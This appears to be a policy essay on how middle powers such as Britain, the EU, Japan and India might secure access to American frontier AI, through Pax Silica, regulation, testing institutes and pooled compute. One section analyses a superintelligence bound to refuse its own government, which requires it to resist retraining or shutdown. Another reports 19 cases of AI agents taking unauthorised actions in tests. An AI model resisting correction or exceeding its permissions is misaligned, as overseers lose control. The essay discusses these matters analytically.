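A supplier country could test whether it had been given a weaker version of a model. One of its ministries and a friendly company in the United States could each give the same 400 tasks to what is supposedly the same model. If the model completed 80 percent of them for the company and 70 percent for the ministry, chance would be a poor explanation, because the gap is more than three times its standard error of about 3 percentage points. The ministry would have to keep the tasks secret and draw them from ordinary work, so that the developer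 could not recognise the test.

No such test can reveal a model that the developer uses only internally or supplies only to American agencies. Britain's agreement fails this way in *AI 2027*. A serious guarantee would therefore require developers to tell partner governments about their strongest internal models, which American officials would probably resist more than any clause on price.

### Forethought's plan for keeping weight

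In 2026, Forethought's newsletter published a two-stage plan for the UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe. The plan predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence in American data centres, and suggests that the United States might eventually produce 99 percent of the world's output. But it argues that either the United States or China could develop superintelligence first, or win the industrial expansion that follows, so the United States needs its allies' help to beat China. It proposes that the allies help on condition that they keep access to frontier AI and new military technology.

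In the first stage, middle powers try to keep as much economic and military weight as they can while AI improves. They could host secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, which would also give the developers some bargaining power against their own government. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, with a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes the campus as a joint project with the United States. However, an American company remains under American jurisdiction even when its data centre is abroad.

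Wide adoption of AI companies' models would make a cut-off expensive for those companies, but a country that runs its hospitals on a foreign model may lose far more than the company loses in fees. Large investments in AI companies, once they sell shares to the public, could be exchanged for guarantees of access, though shareholders cannot overrule an export order, even if they can influence the company. The plan also recommends diplomatic and military support for American aims, and investment in factories, robots, batteries and other physical assets that become more useful as AI improves.

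On Forethought's more hopeful assumptions, access to AI alone might keep middle powers prosperous. AI has to work with factories, skilled people, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI adds 100 units of value, developers keep 20, and 70 percent of the rest goes abroad, foreigners receive 56 units. If developers keep 60, foreigners receive 28. The foreign share would also shrink if AI made it cheap to build new factories in America, as one would expect superintelligence to do.

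### Would anyone believe a turn to China?

The plan depends on having an alternative to American AI, and Forethought sees Chinese AI as the only one. It argues that if Washington refuses access, middle powers should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China in return for Chinese models. Forethought concedes that governments currently consider this far from acceptable, but expects that to change as they realise what powerful AI means for their security.

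The threat makes almost no sense for Taiwan, since China claims the island and the United States is its main protector. Japan and South Korea also rely on American forces, and Japan's government would carry out the threat only if it feared losing AI access more than facing China alone. European states are farther from China, but they depend on American help against Russia. The United States can also block many Dutch sales of chipmaking machines to China.

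States that can more easily deal with both the United States and China tend to supply less of what the AI leader needs. Kazakhstan signed up to the American supply-chain initiative Pax Silica and also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). India and the Gulf states also have some room to work with both, but none of these countries makes EUV machines or most of the world's HBM.

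Preparing to defect may also undermine the access it is meant to secure. A commentary for AI Frontiers argues that if the superpowers treat AI mainly as a military resource, an ally will have to show that it is indispensable and trustworthy, for example by enforcing export controls and guarding model weights. A government that openly considers selling lithography machines to Beijing would struggle to show that it can be trusted. China could also cut off a new customer, as it has withheld rare earths and Nexperia's chips to get its way before.

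A smaller and more believable step is to use Chinese open-weight models. Companies can already download ones that Brookings calls near-frontier, without any change of alliances. Using them would reduce the harm from an American cut-off but would not punish the United States for it, so it gives middle powers a fallback but only modest leverage. The fallback also depends on Beijing continuing to allow the release of good models.

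### Data centres as a deterrent

Once the United States has superintelligence, it may no longer need foreign chips. To keep the bargain in force after that, Forethought suggests that allies demand the ability to disable American data centres, which they would use if Washington withdrew access. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project. A related proposal would put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

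As in nuclear deterrence, nobody expects to carry out the threat, but even a doubtful threat can be enough if the loss would be large. For example, if breaking the deal is worth 30 units to the United States and the data centres are worth 200, Washington should keep its word as long as it sees more than a 15 percent chance that the allies would act.

But the United States would have to accept that its data centres were vulnerable to attack, or allies would have to acquire the means to attack a nuclear power that was defending them. A false alarm could start a war. Deterrence also requires a clear violation, and few governments would destroy a data centre because its AI service had slowed down. The same machines might be running the allies' own hospitals. Forethought treats the idea as a late-stage option, for when governments understand the strategic stakes, but by then a more capable United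 States might be able to protect its systems or move them.

### Binding a superintelligence

The second stage is a backup in case middle powers lose their economic and military weight anyway. They would first demand a pause in AI development and, if that failed, demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China subdue other states. The United States could still outgrow every other country, but its AI would not attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought also mentions a stronger version, in which the AI ensures that other countries get equal access to frontier models.

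In the optimistic case, the United States has little desire to conquer its allies, so it would lose little by giving up that option, and in exchange it would get their cooperation and a lower risk of attack. The plan calls for middle powers with nuclear weapons to keep forces that could survive a first strike, to strengthen their position in such a negotiation.

Forethought itself raises a serious objection. A refusal binds the United States only if Americans cannot retrain the system, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or destroy the computers it runs on. The country would in effect have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently, which voters might regard as insane. Foreign inspectors would face an equally difficult task, because they would have to check how developers trained the system and also judge whether people and other AIs could together overpower it. The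 post compares that judgment to predicting the winner of a civil war.

It therefore expects a gradual transfer of control at best, with no clear date after which humans could not take control back. Middle powers would have to start early, since their leverage shrinks as the American lead grows. They could ask to see the written rules for how AI behaves in the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Those requests are useful even if nobody ever builds a binding superintelligence, and they require much less trust.

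The author, who lives in Britain and admits to being biased, also asks whether the world should want the plan to succeed. If one country dominated and its political system failed, the failure would be global, and democracy looks sturdier in many middle powers than in America. Middle powers would also have a reason to support democracy and competition among AI companies in the United States. But a world with more strong powers may have more wars and more reckless races, and threats such as engineered diseases may be harder to contain. Alerting more governments to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

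### Leicht's alternative: be useful and import well

Leicht had earlier proposed a bargain that relies much less on threats. He advises middle powers to find a bottleneck, a sector that better AI needs in order to have real-world effects, and to build economic and foreign policy around it. Cheap intelligence makes the other inputs to production more valuable. These bottlenecks include lithography, but also industrial data, robotics and the factories that would make an AI-designed vaccine. Germany, Italy and India therefore have something to offer even though they do not make leading chips.

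In one argument, AI multiplies what a country already has. Suppose China has 30 units of industrial capacity, the United States has 17, and Germany and Japan together have 13. To match China's output alone, the United States would need AI that multiplied output by about 1.8 times as much as China's AI did. With Germany and Japan as allies, it would need no AI advantage. The United States would then have a reason to offer them model access, compute and protection against AI-powered attacks in exchange for their help.

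This works as long as factories remain slow to build. Leicht acknowledges that advanced AI might let the United States expand its own industry quickly, but doubts that American leaders would rely on that in a close contest. He assumes rapid progress over a decade rather than a sudden leap, so his plan and Forethought's partly address different futures. An advantage of his plan is that a country would still own better factories if AI proved disappointing. It may also be easier to sell to voters, because it supports existing industries.

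In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht prefers framework agreements to ordinary subscriptions, which leave the terms to young companies that often change their prices and products. Under a framework agreement, a government buys some services directly and sets guarantees for the contracts that the country's private companies sign. Leicht would also use several providers and add enough domestic security infrastructure for the most sensitive uses. Buyers would still have some exposure to their suppliers, because nobody can stockpile AI capability.

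He considers a complete cut-off a last resort for the exporter, because it would destroy the country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June episode casts some doubt on this, because the European Union joined Pax Silica that month while Fable 5 was still switched off. The interruption was a mild test, but it did not drive away the largest group of foreign customers.

Brookings goes further than Leicht in avoiding confrontation. It says middle powers should not use their positions in lithography or memory to apply pressure, but should make mutual dependence more visible as a reason for both sides to show restraint. This is sensible diplomacy, but dependence will restrain Washington only if it believes a supplier might stop deliveries.

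### What Pax Silica offers

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a general bargain between the United States and its suppliers. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF, *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, 2026). It covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and aims to reduce dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department always described it as more about AI than chips, although some Indian commentators expected a semiconductor club whose members could enforce chokepoints.

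Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026, by ITIF's count. Other counts run from 24 to 26, perhaps because they treat the EU and Taiwan differently. France at first opposed EU participation. According to *EU reportedly set to join US-led 'Pax Silica'*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times based on a Euronews report, France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe and as contrary to the EU's efforts to depend less on foreign technology. Greece, Finland and Sweden had by then joined on their own.

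Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", covering the full range of AI technology. The declaration specifies no model, quantity or notice period and provides no way to complain, so it would be hard to argue that the June cut-off breached it. The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries had signed by August, is similarly loose. Its signatories support regulation that favours innovation and intend to work together to "expand access to AI compute".

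Members of Pax Silica have received little from it so far. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, finds few tangible outcomes: a training initiative with Stanford University, a pilot project to modernise customs and shipping in Panama, a proposed industrial park in the Philippines, and plans for an investment fund with money from Japan, Singapore and the Emirates. He still considers Pax Silica the best available way for the United States to lead in technology alongside partners, but wants firm investments by its first anniversary. He also reports criticism that it is non-binding and leaves out Canada.

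Buyers' promises can be more precise. Under its trade agreement with the United States, the EU is to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Global Times. A European negotiator could reasonably have asked for an equally specific commitment on models.

Washington may also want exclusivity. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. China's new organisation is the likely target, but the draft does not name China, and the wording could also cover a group of middle powers trying to build their own AI capacity. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

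The next agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, focused on protecting technology. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed it on 15 November 2026. The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the sensitive technologies and infrastructure that members should safeguard and provides for working groups. The State Department plans for these groups to cover supply chains, security and AI adoption, but the declaration does not guarantee anyone access to a model. The EU did not sign. According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), its member states had objected to vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate, and disliked the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration uses for AI in general.

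### Access agreements in 2026

Actual access has come through separate arrangements, mostly for security agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until an American review was complete. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

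A month later, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had unusually good relations with the developers and could offer them expert testing, but its access still depended on conversations with Washington.

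The EU waited longer for access. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had gained access to Mythos 5 after negotiations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months. That delay used up between a quarter and half of European defenders' head start over attackers, based on Anthropic's forecast of how soon rivals would catch up.

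NATO members had faced the same dependence before their July summit in Ankara. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, wrote that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of hacking, and that the argument over this would be kept out of the formal sessions. By November OpenAI was supplying cyber-defence models to NATO's communications agency, and it had partnerships with ENISA and the French, German and Polish cybersecurity agencies. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO's use peaked at 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a month. The NATO agency's director said that NATO would use what it learned to compare competing products. This is a sensible way to avoid being overcharged, but it would not protect NATO's access if the US ordered restrictions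 on exporting the models.

None of these arrangements, as reported, makes the supply of chips or machines conditional on access to models. France and the Netherlands came close to linking the two in September. Their joint statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Europe will bridge the tech gap* (2026), describes lithography as a global European advantage, says Europe must remain indispensable in AI and computing, and calls for European action on developing frontier models and securing access to them. But it does not propose supplying chips or machines in exchange for that access.

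## What leverage do markets, rules and talent give?

Most middle powers have no lithography machines or memory chips to trade for AI, but their customers, laws and researchers give them some say in how a developer sells AI on their territory. These help much less when the US government forbids the developer to sell there at all, as it did in June 2026.

### When closing a market hurts the seller

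A developer will accept a country's conditions if leaving would cost it more than complying. Suppose a market brings in 10 units a year, serving it costs 6 and obeying its rules costs 3. The developer earns 1 unit by staying, so it stays. But if compute is scarce, and customers in places without those rules would pay 10 units for the same capacity, it earns 4 by leaving. A shortage of compute therefore weakens any threat to close a market, as Daan Juijn warns in the case of the EU.

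Two disputes in 2023 show how much the cost of compliance matters. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check, all of which were cheap to add. Canada passed a law to make Google and Meta pay publishers for news. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta, which said news was worth little to it, removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

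### India has the users but not the revenue

India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to an OpenAI executive (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*). OpenAI put the number at over 100 million in February 2026, a Chinese technology site reports (杨, 2026, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*). The executive said the number had doubled since January, but gave no new total. If the January figure was close to the February one, India now has roughly 200 million users. OpenAI's products reach 1.2 billion people each week (Abrar, 2026, *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji*), so one in six of them would be a ChatGPT user in India.

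Indian users bring in little money so far. OpenAI's Go plan costs under $5 a month in India, and Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025 got a year of it free. The first free years have just run out, so OpenAI is now finding out how many people will pay. If 5 percent of 200 million users paid $5 a month, that would bring in $600 million a year.

Business customers are worth far more. Anthropic had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and its five largest customers provided about a quarter of it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). On average, each spent about $1.65 billion in those nine months, nearly three times what all those Indian subscribers would pay OpenAI in a year.

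Advertising could narrow the gap, because it earns money from people who never subscribe. OpenAI's advertising revenue has reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and the company has just opened its self-service ad tool to Indian companies. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide As Advertising Revenue Hits $1 Billion* reports that a growing share of that revenue comes from advertisers outside the United States, but OpenAI did not say how large the share is. Anthropic's prospectus discloses nothing specific about Indian customers, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Without such figures, a government may not know how much of a developer's revenue it could threaten.

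India already influences OpenAI without threatening it. Abrar reports that the company is considering a separate version of its products for India, built around voice, Android phones and unreliable connections. It has also agreed to use a data centre in India that will start at 100 megawatts and could grow to a gigawatt, compared with five gigawatts for the campus planned in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI has commercial reasons for all of this, so it is little evidence of whether India could make the company act against its commercial interests.

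In Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, Indian technology investor Anirudh Suri proposes that a group of middle powers, such as India, France and Japan, offer AI companies access to its markets. In return, the companies would have to build local data centres, train engineers, invest in research and share their models' weights. If the United States restricted access to models or chips, the group would threaten to switch to open-weight models and chips based on RISC-V, an open design standard.

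Developers might agree to every demand except handing over the weights, their most valuable asset. Even if a company agreed to that, the US government would probably block the transfer. The threat to switch is more believable from a customer-service centre, which can use a slightly weaker model, than from an agency defending a power grid. Closing the market would also take a useful tool away from over 100 million Indians, who could then vote against their government.

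*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, adds that a country may be able to use its market power only once, after which providers will look for customers elsewhere. According to the memo, which draws on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, a bargain over access is most viable for countries with something else the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

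Data could give India some leverage over OpenAI, which says that how fast it adds Indian languages to its voice products depends on the supply of training data. But a company keeps what its models have learned from data, just as it keeps chips that have been delivered. So India would do better to license recordings in stages than to hand over a large collection at once.

### What twenty governments have put into law

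Regulation sets standing conditions on market access, so a government does not have to threaten to close its market each time it wants something. In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues examined which conditions middle powers have imposed. They searched twenty jurisdictions for laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal specifically with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They read the original texts and recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

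The search found 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions (22 percent) are binding law. The European Union and Brazil account for more than half of those 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Britain has 12, but none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

Rules on testing have the same weakness. Of 136 provisions, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's AI Framework Act, although the study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher and comes with two further conditions, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations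 would face the EU's stricter duties but not South Korea's.

Bans rarely affect developers either. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. A Brazilian court or an Australian broadcaster can obey a rule on use without OpenAI changing its model.

The study is limited to legal texts, so it doesn't cover how companies respond to them, and it leaves out defence and national security. Its categories come partly from EU law, which makes the EU's rules look more complete. It counts Japanese ministry guidance as non-binding, although a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand such guidance to mean "obey".

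Schwab and colleagues use their findings to examine an argument by Anton Leicht, who doubts that middle powers can steer frontier developers by regulation. He cites repeated delays in implementing the AI Act and the political difficulty of enforcing it against American companies. He argues that European technology rules used to spread abroad while few politicians paid attention, but that Washington now treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter. Instead, he advises middle powers to regulate how people and companies use AI.

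Schwab and colleagues find that most of the governments they studied apply their AI rules mainly to public agencies, online platforms, banks and other organisations that local authorities supervised before AI arrived. They see this as a different design rather than a failure. Their study cannot show whether Leicht is right about how developers respond to pressure, but it finds that most of these governments have imposed almost no duties on developers that could test his claim.

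Government purchasing may be a better tool than general legislation. Japan's 2026 guideline requires testing before a ministry starts using a generative AI system and again after a major update. Suppliers accept this because they want the contract. If the governments of several large economies asked for the same evidence, a developer could do the tests once and sell to all of them, earning more from compliance at no extra cost.

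### How far do Europe's powers reach?

The EU has the strongest rules of any jurisdiction in the study. Developers must test models with systemic risk by trying to make them misbehave, and must report serious incidents. The European AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market.

Fines are a smaller threat than they seem to a company that is growing very fast. The AI Act caps them for developers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so its maximum fine in 2026 is about $138 million. At its average rate for the first nine months of 2026, the company brings in that much revenue in little more than a day. A fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion, but withdrawal from the market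 would still be the more serious penalty.

Whether European rules change models sold elsewhere is disputed. Companies that rebuilt their data systems to satisfy EU privacy law often found it cheaper to use the same systems everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI rules will not spread this way, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. The opposing argument is that companies that signed the EU's code of practice would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate European version would be expensive.

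I think the second argument is right about testing, because once a developer has checked whether a model helps people build biological weapons, the result holds in every country. The argument is weaker for any requirement that makes a model less useful, because the developer can then delay the model's release in Europe or not release it there. The code also binds only its signatories, and the AI Office may have too few staff to lead the code's implementation.

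The EU can also reach a popular service through other laws. In 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the EU designated under the Digital Services Act, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. That law imposes extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not those users pay. OpenAI has four months to comply, including by identifying and reducing risks to children, elections and public security.

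Brussels can use these powers to stop or restrict a sale, but not to compel one. If Washington bars Anthropic from serving Europeans, the AI Office cannot order the company to serve them, and threatening to remove the model from the market would achieve nothing. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited three months for Mythos 5 despite the EU's rules. European regulation is therefore useful for making models safer once they are available, but it offers little protection against losing access to them.

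### Researchers who can leave

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which gives Britain the closest thing to a frontier laboratory outside the United States and China. But Google owns the company and its models, and controls the computers they run on. British ministers can now block takeovers on national security grounds, but the law covers only deals since November 2020, almost seven years after Google bought DeepMind.

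Britain could in principle restrict the transfer of sensitive research from London to California. This would delay Google, but the company could respond by shifting projects to its American offices and inviting the researchers to follow. Google would lose any staff who refused to move, and Britain would lose the laboratory that gave it influence. DeepMind's presence is valuable because it gives British officials experts to consult and a company that wants good relations with them, but Britain cannot withhold these benefits from Washington.

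Canada's experience shows that a country may gain little from training the pioneers of a technology. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal helped to create modern AI. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and one of his students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Some researchers do return. Aidan Gomez, who had worked at Google, came back to co-found Cohere in Toronto, not because the Canadian government asked him to.

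A democracy also cannot order its citizens home from American laboratories. The United States has more power over them because it decides who gets a visa. IANS reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about tighter immigration rules and about "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

Middle powers can try to recruit AI talent, but it doesn't give them a threat to make. Hindustan Times reports that the United States and China have nearly 70 percent of top AI researchers, which leaves about 30 percent elsewhere. Middle powers could attract more with fast visas and interesting work, particularly if the US government makes foreigners feel unwelcome, but matching American pay for a whole laboratory would be expensive.

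### What is good testing worth?

Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise that developers want. It tests what models can do, looks for ways past their safeguards, and measures how much a model helps a person with a dangerous task. Outside testing can find faults a company has missed and makes its safety claims more believable. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during its tests. Few governments can do this work. Among the documents Schwab and colleagues studied, only the institute's approach and the EU's code of practice mention measuring how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

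But the institute has no legal right to test models and sees only those that companies choose to submit. Most of its counterparts elsewhere are in a similar position.

| Place | Who tests | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers, and the AI Office if it chooses | An order to reduce the risk, a fine or withdrawal |
| Britain | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | Published findings, but no order to change the model |
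| Japan | Suppliers and ministries, for government purchases | The ministry can refuse to buy |
| Singapore | Anyone who adopts the published methods | Nothing in law |
| United Arab Emirates | Outside reviewers, for AI used by licensed financial firms | The central bank can act against the firm |

If an institute demanded too much, developers could turn to private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. These organisations test frontier models before release, although they say that their access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks. An institute could also lose access through no fault of its own, as Britain did when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States.

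Testing would give more leverage if a bad result had consequences, and a country can arrange that without an international treaty. Britain could give its institute power to require changes before a model goes on sale. A smaller state could send evidence of serious incidents to the European AI Office, which can act on it. METR already helps the Office assess the risk that developers will lose control of their systems. Compulsory testing might make companies less willing to show Britain their models early, but voluntary access has already proved unreliable.

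### Can a swing state play both sides?

Some countries may gain influence because both the United States and China want them as partners. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them technological swing states, meaning middle powers with real technical ability and room to work with either side. Tran argues that governments rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules because nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers. The two superpowers cannot reliably verify each other's systems, so a capable third country can offer checks that others trust, translate between different rules, or delay choosing a side.

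Tran uses South Korea as an example of delay. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix had large plants there. Seoul obtained waivers that let those plants keep receiving American tools without a licence for each shipment, which gave the companies time to plan. In Tran's account, Washington had to be careful because too much pressure might push South Korea towards Beijing.

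Singapore chooses different partners for different issues. It is a centre for undersea cables and American cloud companies, and its voluntary AI framework combines standards from several international bodies. India works through diplomacy. As host of the G20 in 2023, it shifted discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development and inclusion. It also works on AI principles with the United States, Japan and Australia.

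The evidence for this kind of leverage is thin. South Korea's waivers depended on Washington, which announced in August 2025 that it would end them and later replaced them with annual approvals. Tran also credits South Korea's strategy for its place in the top tier of a January 2025 US rule on AI chip exports, which the Trump administration dropped before it took effect. But the rule rewarded alliance rather than hedging, since the top tier consisted of close US allies, while India and Singapore were placed in the second.

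India and Singapore have succeeded mostly in shaping the wording of international documents. This has some value because governments borrow ideas from one another, but G20 language does not supply India with chips or guarantee it access to a model. The two countries have not brought their own region together either. Schwab and colleagues find that South Korea's binding law differs as much from the voluntary methods of Japan and Singapore as either approach does from the EU's.

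Tran acknowledges that staying outside both camps has become harder and does not claim that the three governments planned these strategies. All three have since joined Pax Silica. They can still trade with China and use its open models, but Washington has less reason to fear that they will change sides.

A group of swing states would be harder to ignore than a single one. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance describes a possible "third stack", in which middle powers combine open models with hardware from several sources and agree on common standards for buying AI. It warns that Washington might see this as a threat to national security and try to prevent it by negotiating with members separately. India would probably get one of the better offers because of its users, data and engineers, and if it accepted, the group would lose its largest market.

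## How far would pooled public compute go?

Neither threats nor bargains guarantee a middle power access to American models, so some researchers want such states to train their own on shared computers. Public clusters in the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India together have about 8 percent of the computing power of the largest American data centre. That is enough to train a large model and keep essential services running during a cut-off, but too little to keep pace with the leading developers.

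### Three ways to pool

The simplest way to pool compute is to share time on existing machines. A Canadian team might use a German supercomputer for a month, and a German team could later use a Canadian one. This costs little and helps researchers whose own country lacks a suitable machine, but it doesn't increase the total number of chips.

States can also jointly buy a machine that none of them could afford alone, though they then have to agree on who hosts it and who uses it. The EU and European governments have bought supercomputers this way for years through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking.

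The most ambitious method is to link computers in several countries for a single training run. A coalition needs this only if none of its sites is big enough, as is the case for middle powers.

### Why linked sites are worth less than their sum

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to adjust the model's weights. If several sites share the work, they have to combine their adjustments before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, every exchange involves 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits, which takes 160 seconds over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the computing in each step takes ten seconds, the chips are idle 94 percent of the time.

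Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train alone for longer between exchanges. If the sites exchange results only every 200 steps, they compute for 2,000 seconds and wait for 160, so waiting takes up about 7 percent of the total time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

Public clusters also use different chips. The big German supercomputer has Nvidia processors and the Finnish one has AMD's, so engineers have to adapt and tune the training software for each. If every site gets an equal share of the work, the fast sites wait for the slow ones.

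Most of these machines are busy, too. Climate scientists and drug researchers have already been promised time on them, and would have to wait if a government took a whole machine for three months. Security also gets harder with every added site, because each normally holds a copy of the model and a thief needs to break into only one.

These problems mostly disappear once a model is finished. Each site can then run its own copy and answer its own users, without exchanging anything with the others.

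### A blueprint for "AI bridge powers"

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for pooling. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, and K. VijayRaghavan, a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government. Others work at Oxford, the Paris Peace Forum and South Korea's leading technical university. They write for "AI bridge powers", their term for countries that have significant talent, data and computing power but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone.

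In their view, such a country has four options. It can buy access to closed models, but the supplier can withdraw it. It can adopt open models, but these are behind the frontier, and governments may stop developers from releasing them once they become dangerous enough. It can back a national company, which would probably be too small. The fourth option, which they prefer, is a multinational partnership, because training a model costs the same however many countries use it afterwards. Ten countries that share one training run each pay a tenth of the bill.

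The *Blueprint*'s inventory of computing power is short and entirely European. It lists JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 chips, and Alice Recoque, a French machine of the same class planned for 2026. It also counts on five "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with EU support, each with more than 100,000 chips by 2027. The *Blueprint* values all this at over €20 billion in EU commitments.

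They estimate the frontier's requirements in dollars rather than chips. The first row below is the cost of the most expensive training run, which counts hardware only for the part of its life that the run uses up. The second is the cost of buying the leading cluster.

| Projected cost, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

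Both rows start from systems built by Elon Musk's company xAI and assume that past growth continues, at 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for clusters. The paper warns that this method is unreliable and cites much higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive that a training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

Abecassis and colleagues conclude that existing, planned and "within-reach" compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models for the next few years, but that keeping up after that would probably take significantly more investment. They do not expect the partnership to match American spending, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier with less money. They also think researchers would come home for such a project, because 87 of the 100 most-cited people in machine learning come from or work in countries other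 than the United States and China. That count includes people now working in American laboratories, so it is the number the partnership could try to recruit.

The *Blueprint* cites a project between the University of Bristol and GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, as evidence that countries can link their computers. The two are working on federated learning, in which each centre trains a model on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. This method is useful for hospital records, but the project doesn't show that the same centres could train a frontier model together at a reasonable speed.

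### A year later

The *Blueprint* projected that the leading cluster in 2026 would cost $5.7 billion, which was far too low. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the capital cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion and that of the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $39.3 billion. These figures may not be directly comparable with the projection, since the *Blueprint* includes only computing hardware. But even if hardware were just half of the Abilene cost, it would come to $15.6 billion, nearly three times the projection.

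The sites have also grown faster than the paper assumed. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. At that rate, a pool that stays the same size shrinks by half relative to the largest site every seven months.

By contrast, the outlook for European supply has worsened. The *Blueprint* expected the gigafactories to have at least 500,000 chips by 2027. The current rules require only 220,000 in their first phase, and the gigafactories are unlikely to open before late 2028.

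### What governments have bought

The usual unit for adding up different machines is the H100-equivalent, which measures a chip's speed against Nvidia's H100, a popular model from 2022. One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5. The unit ignores memory and networking, so it overstates what older and scattered machines can do.

The table leaves out private data centres, except for the EU gigafactories and the Indian scheme, in which companies own the chips and the government subsidises their use. Most figures for countries outside the EU date from 2024 and 2025, and governments may have bought more since.

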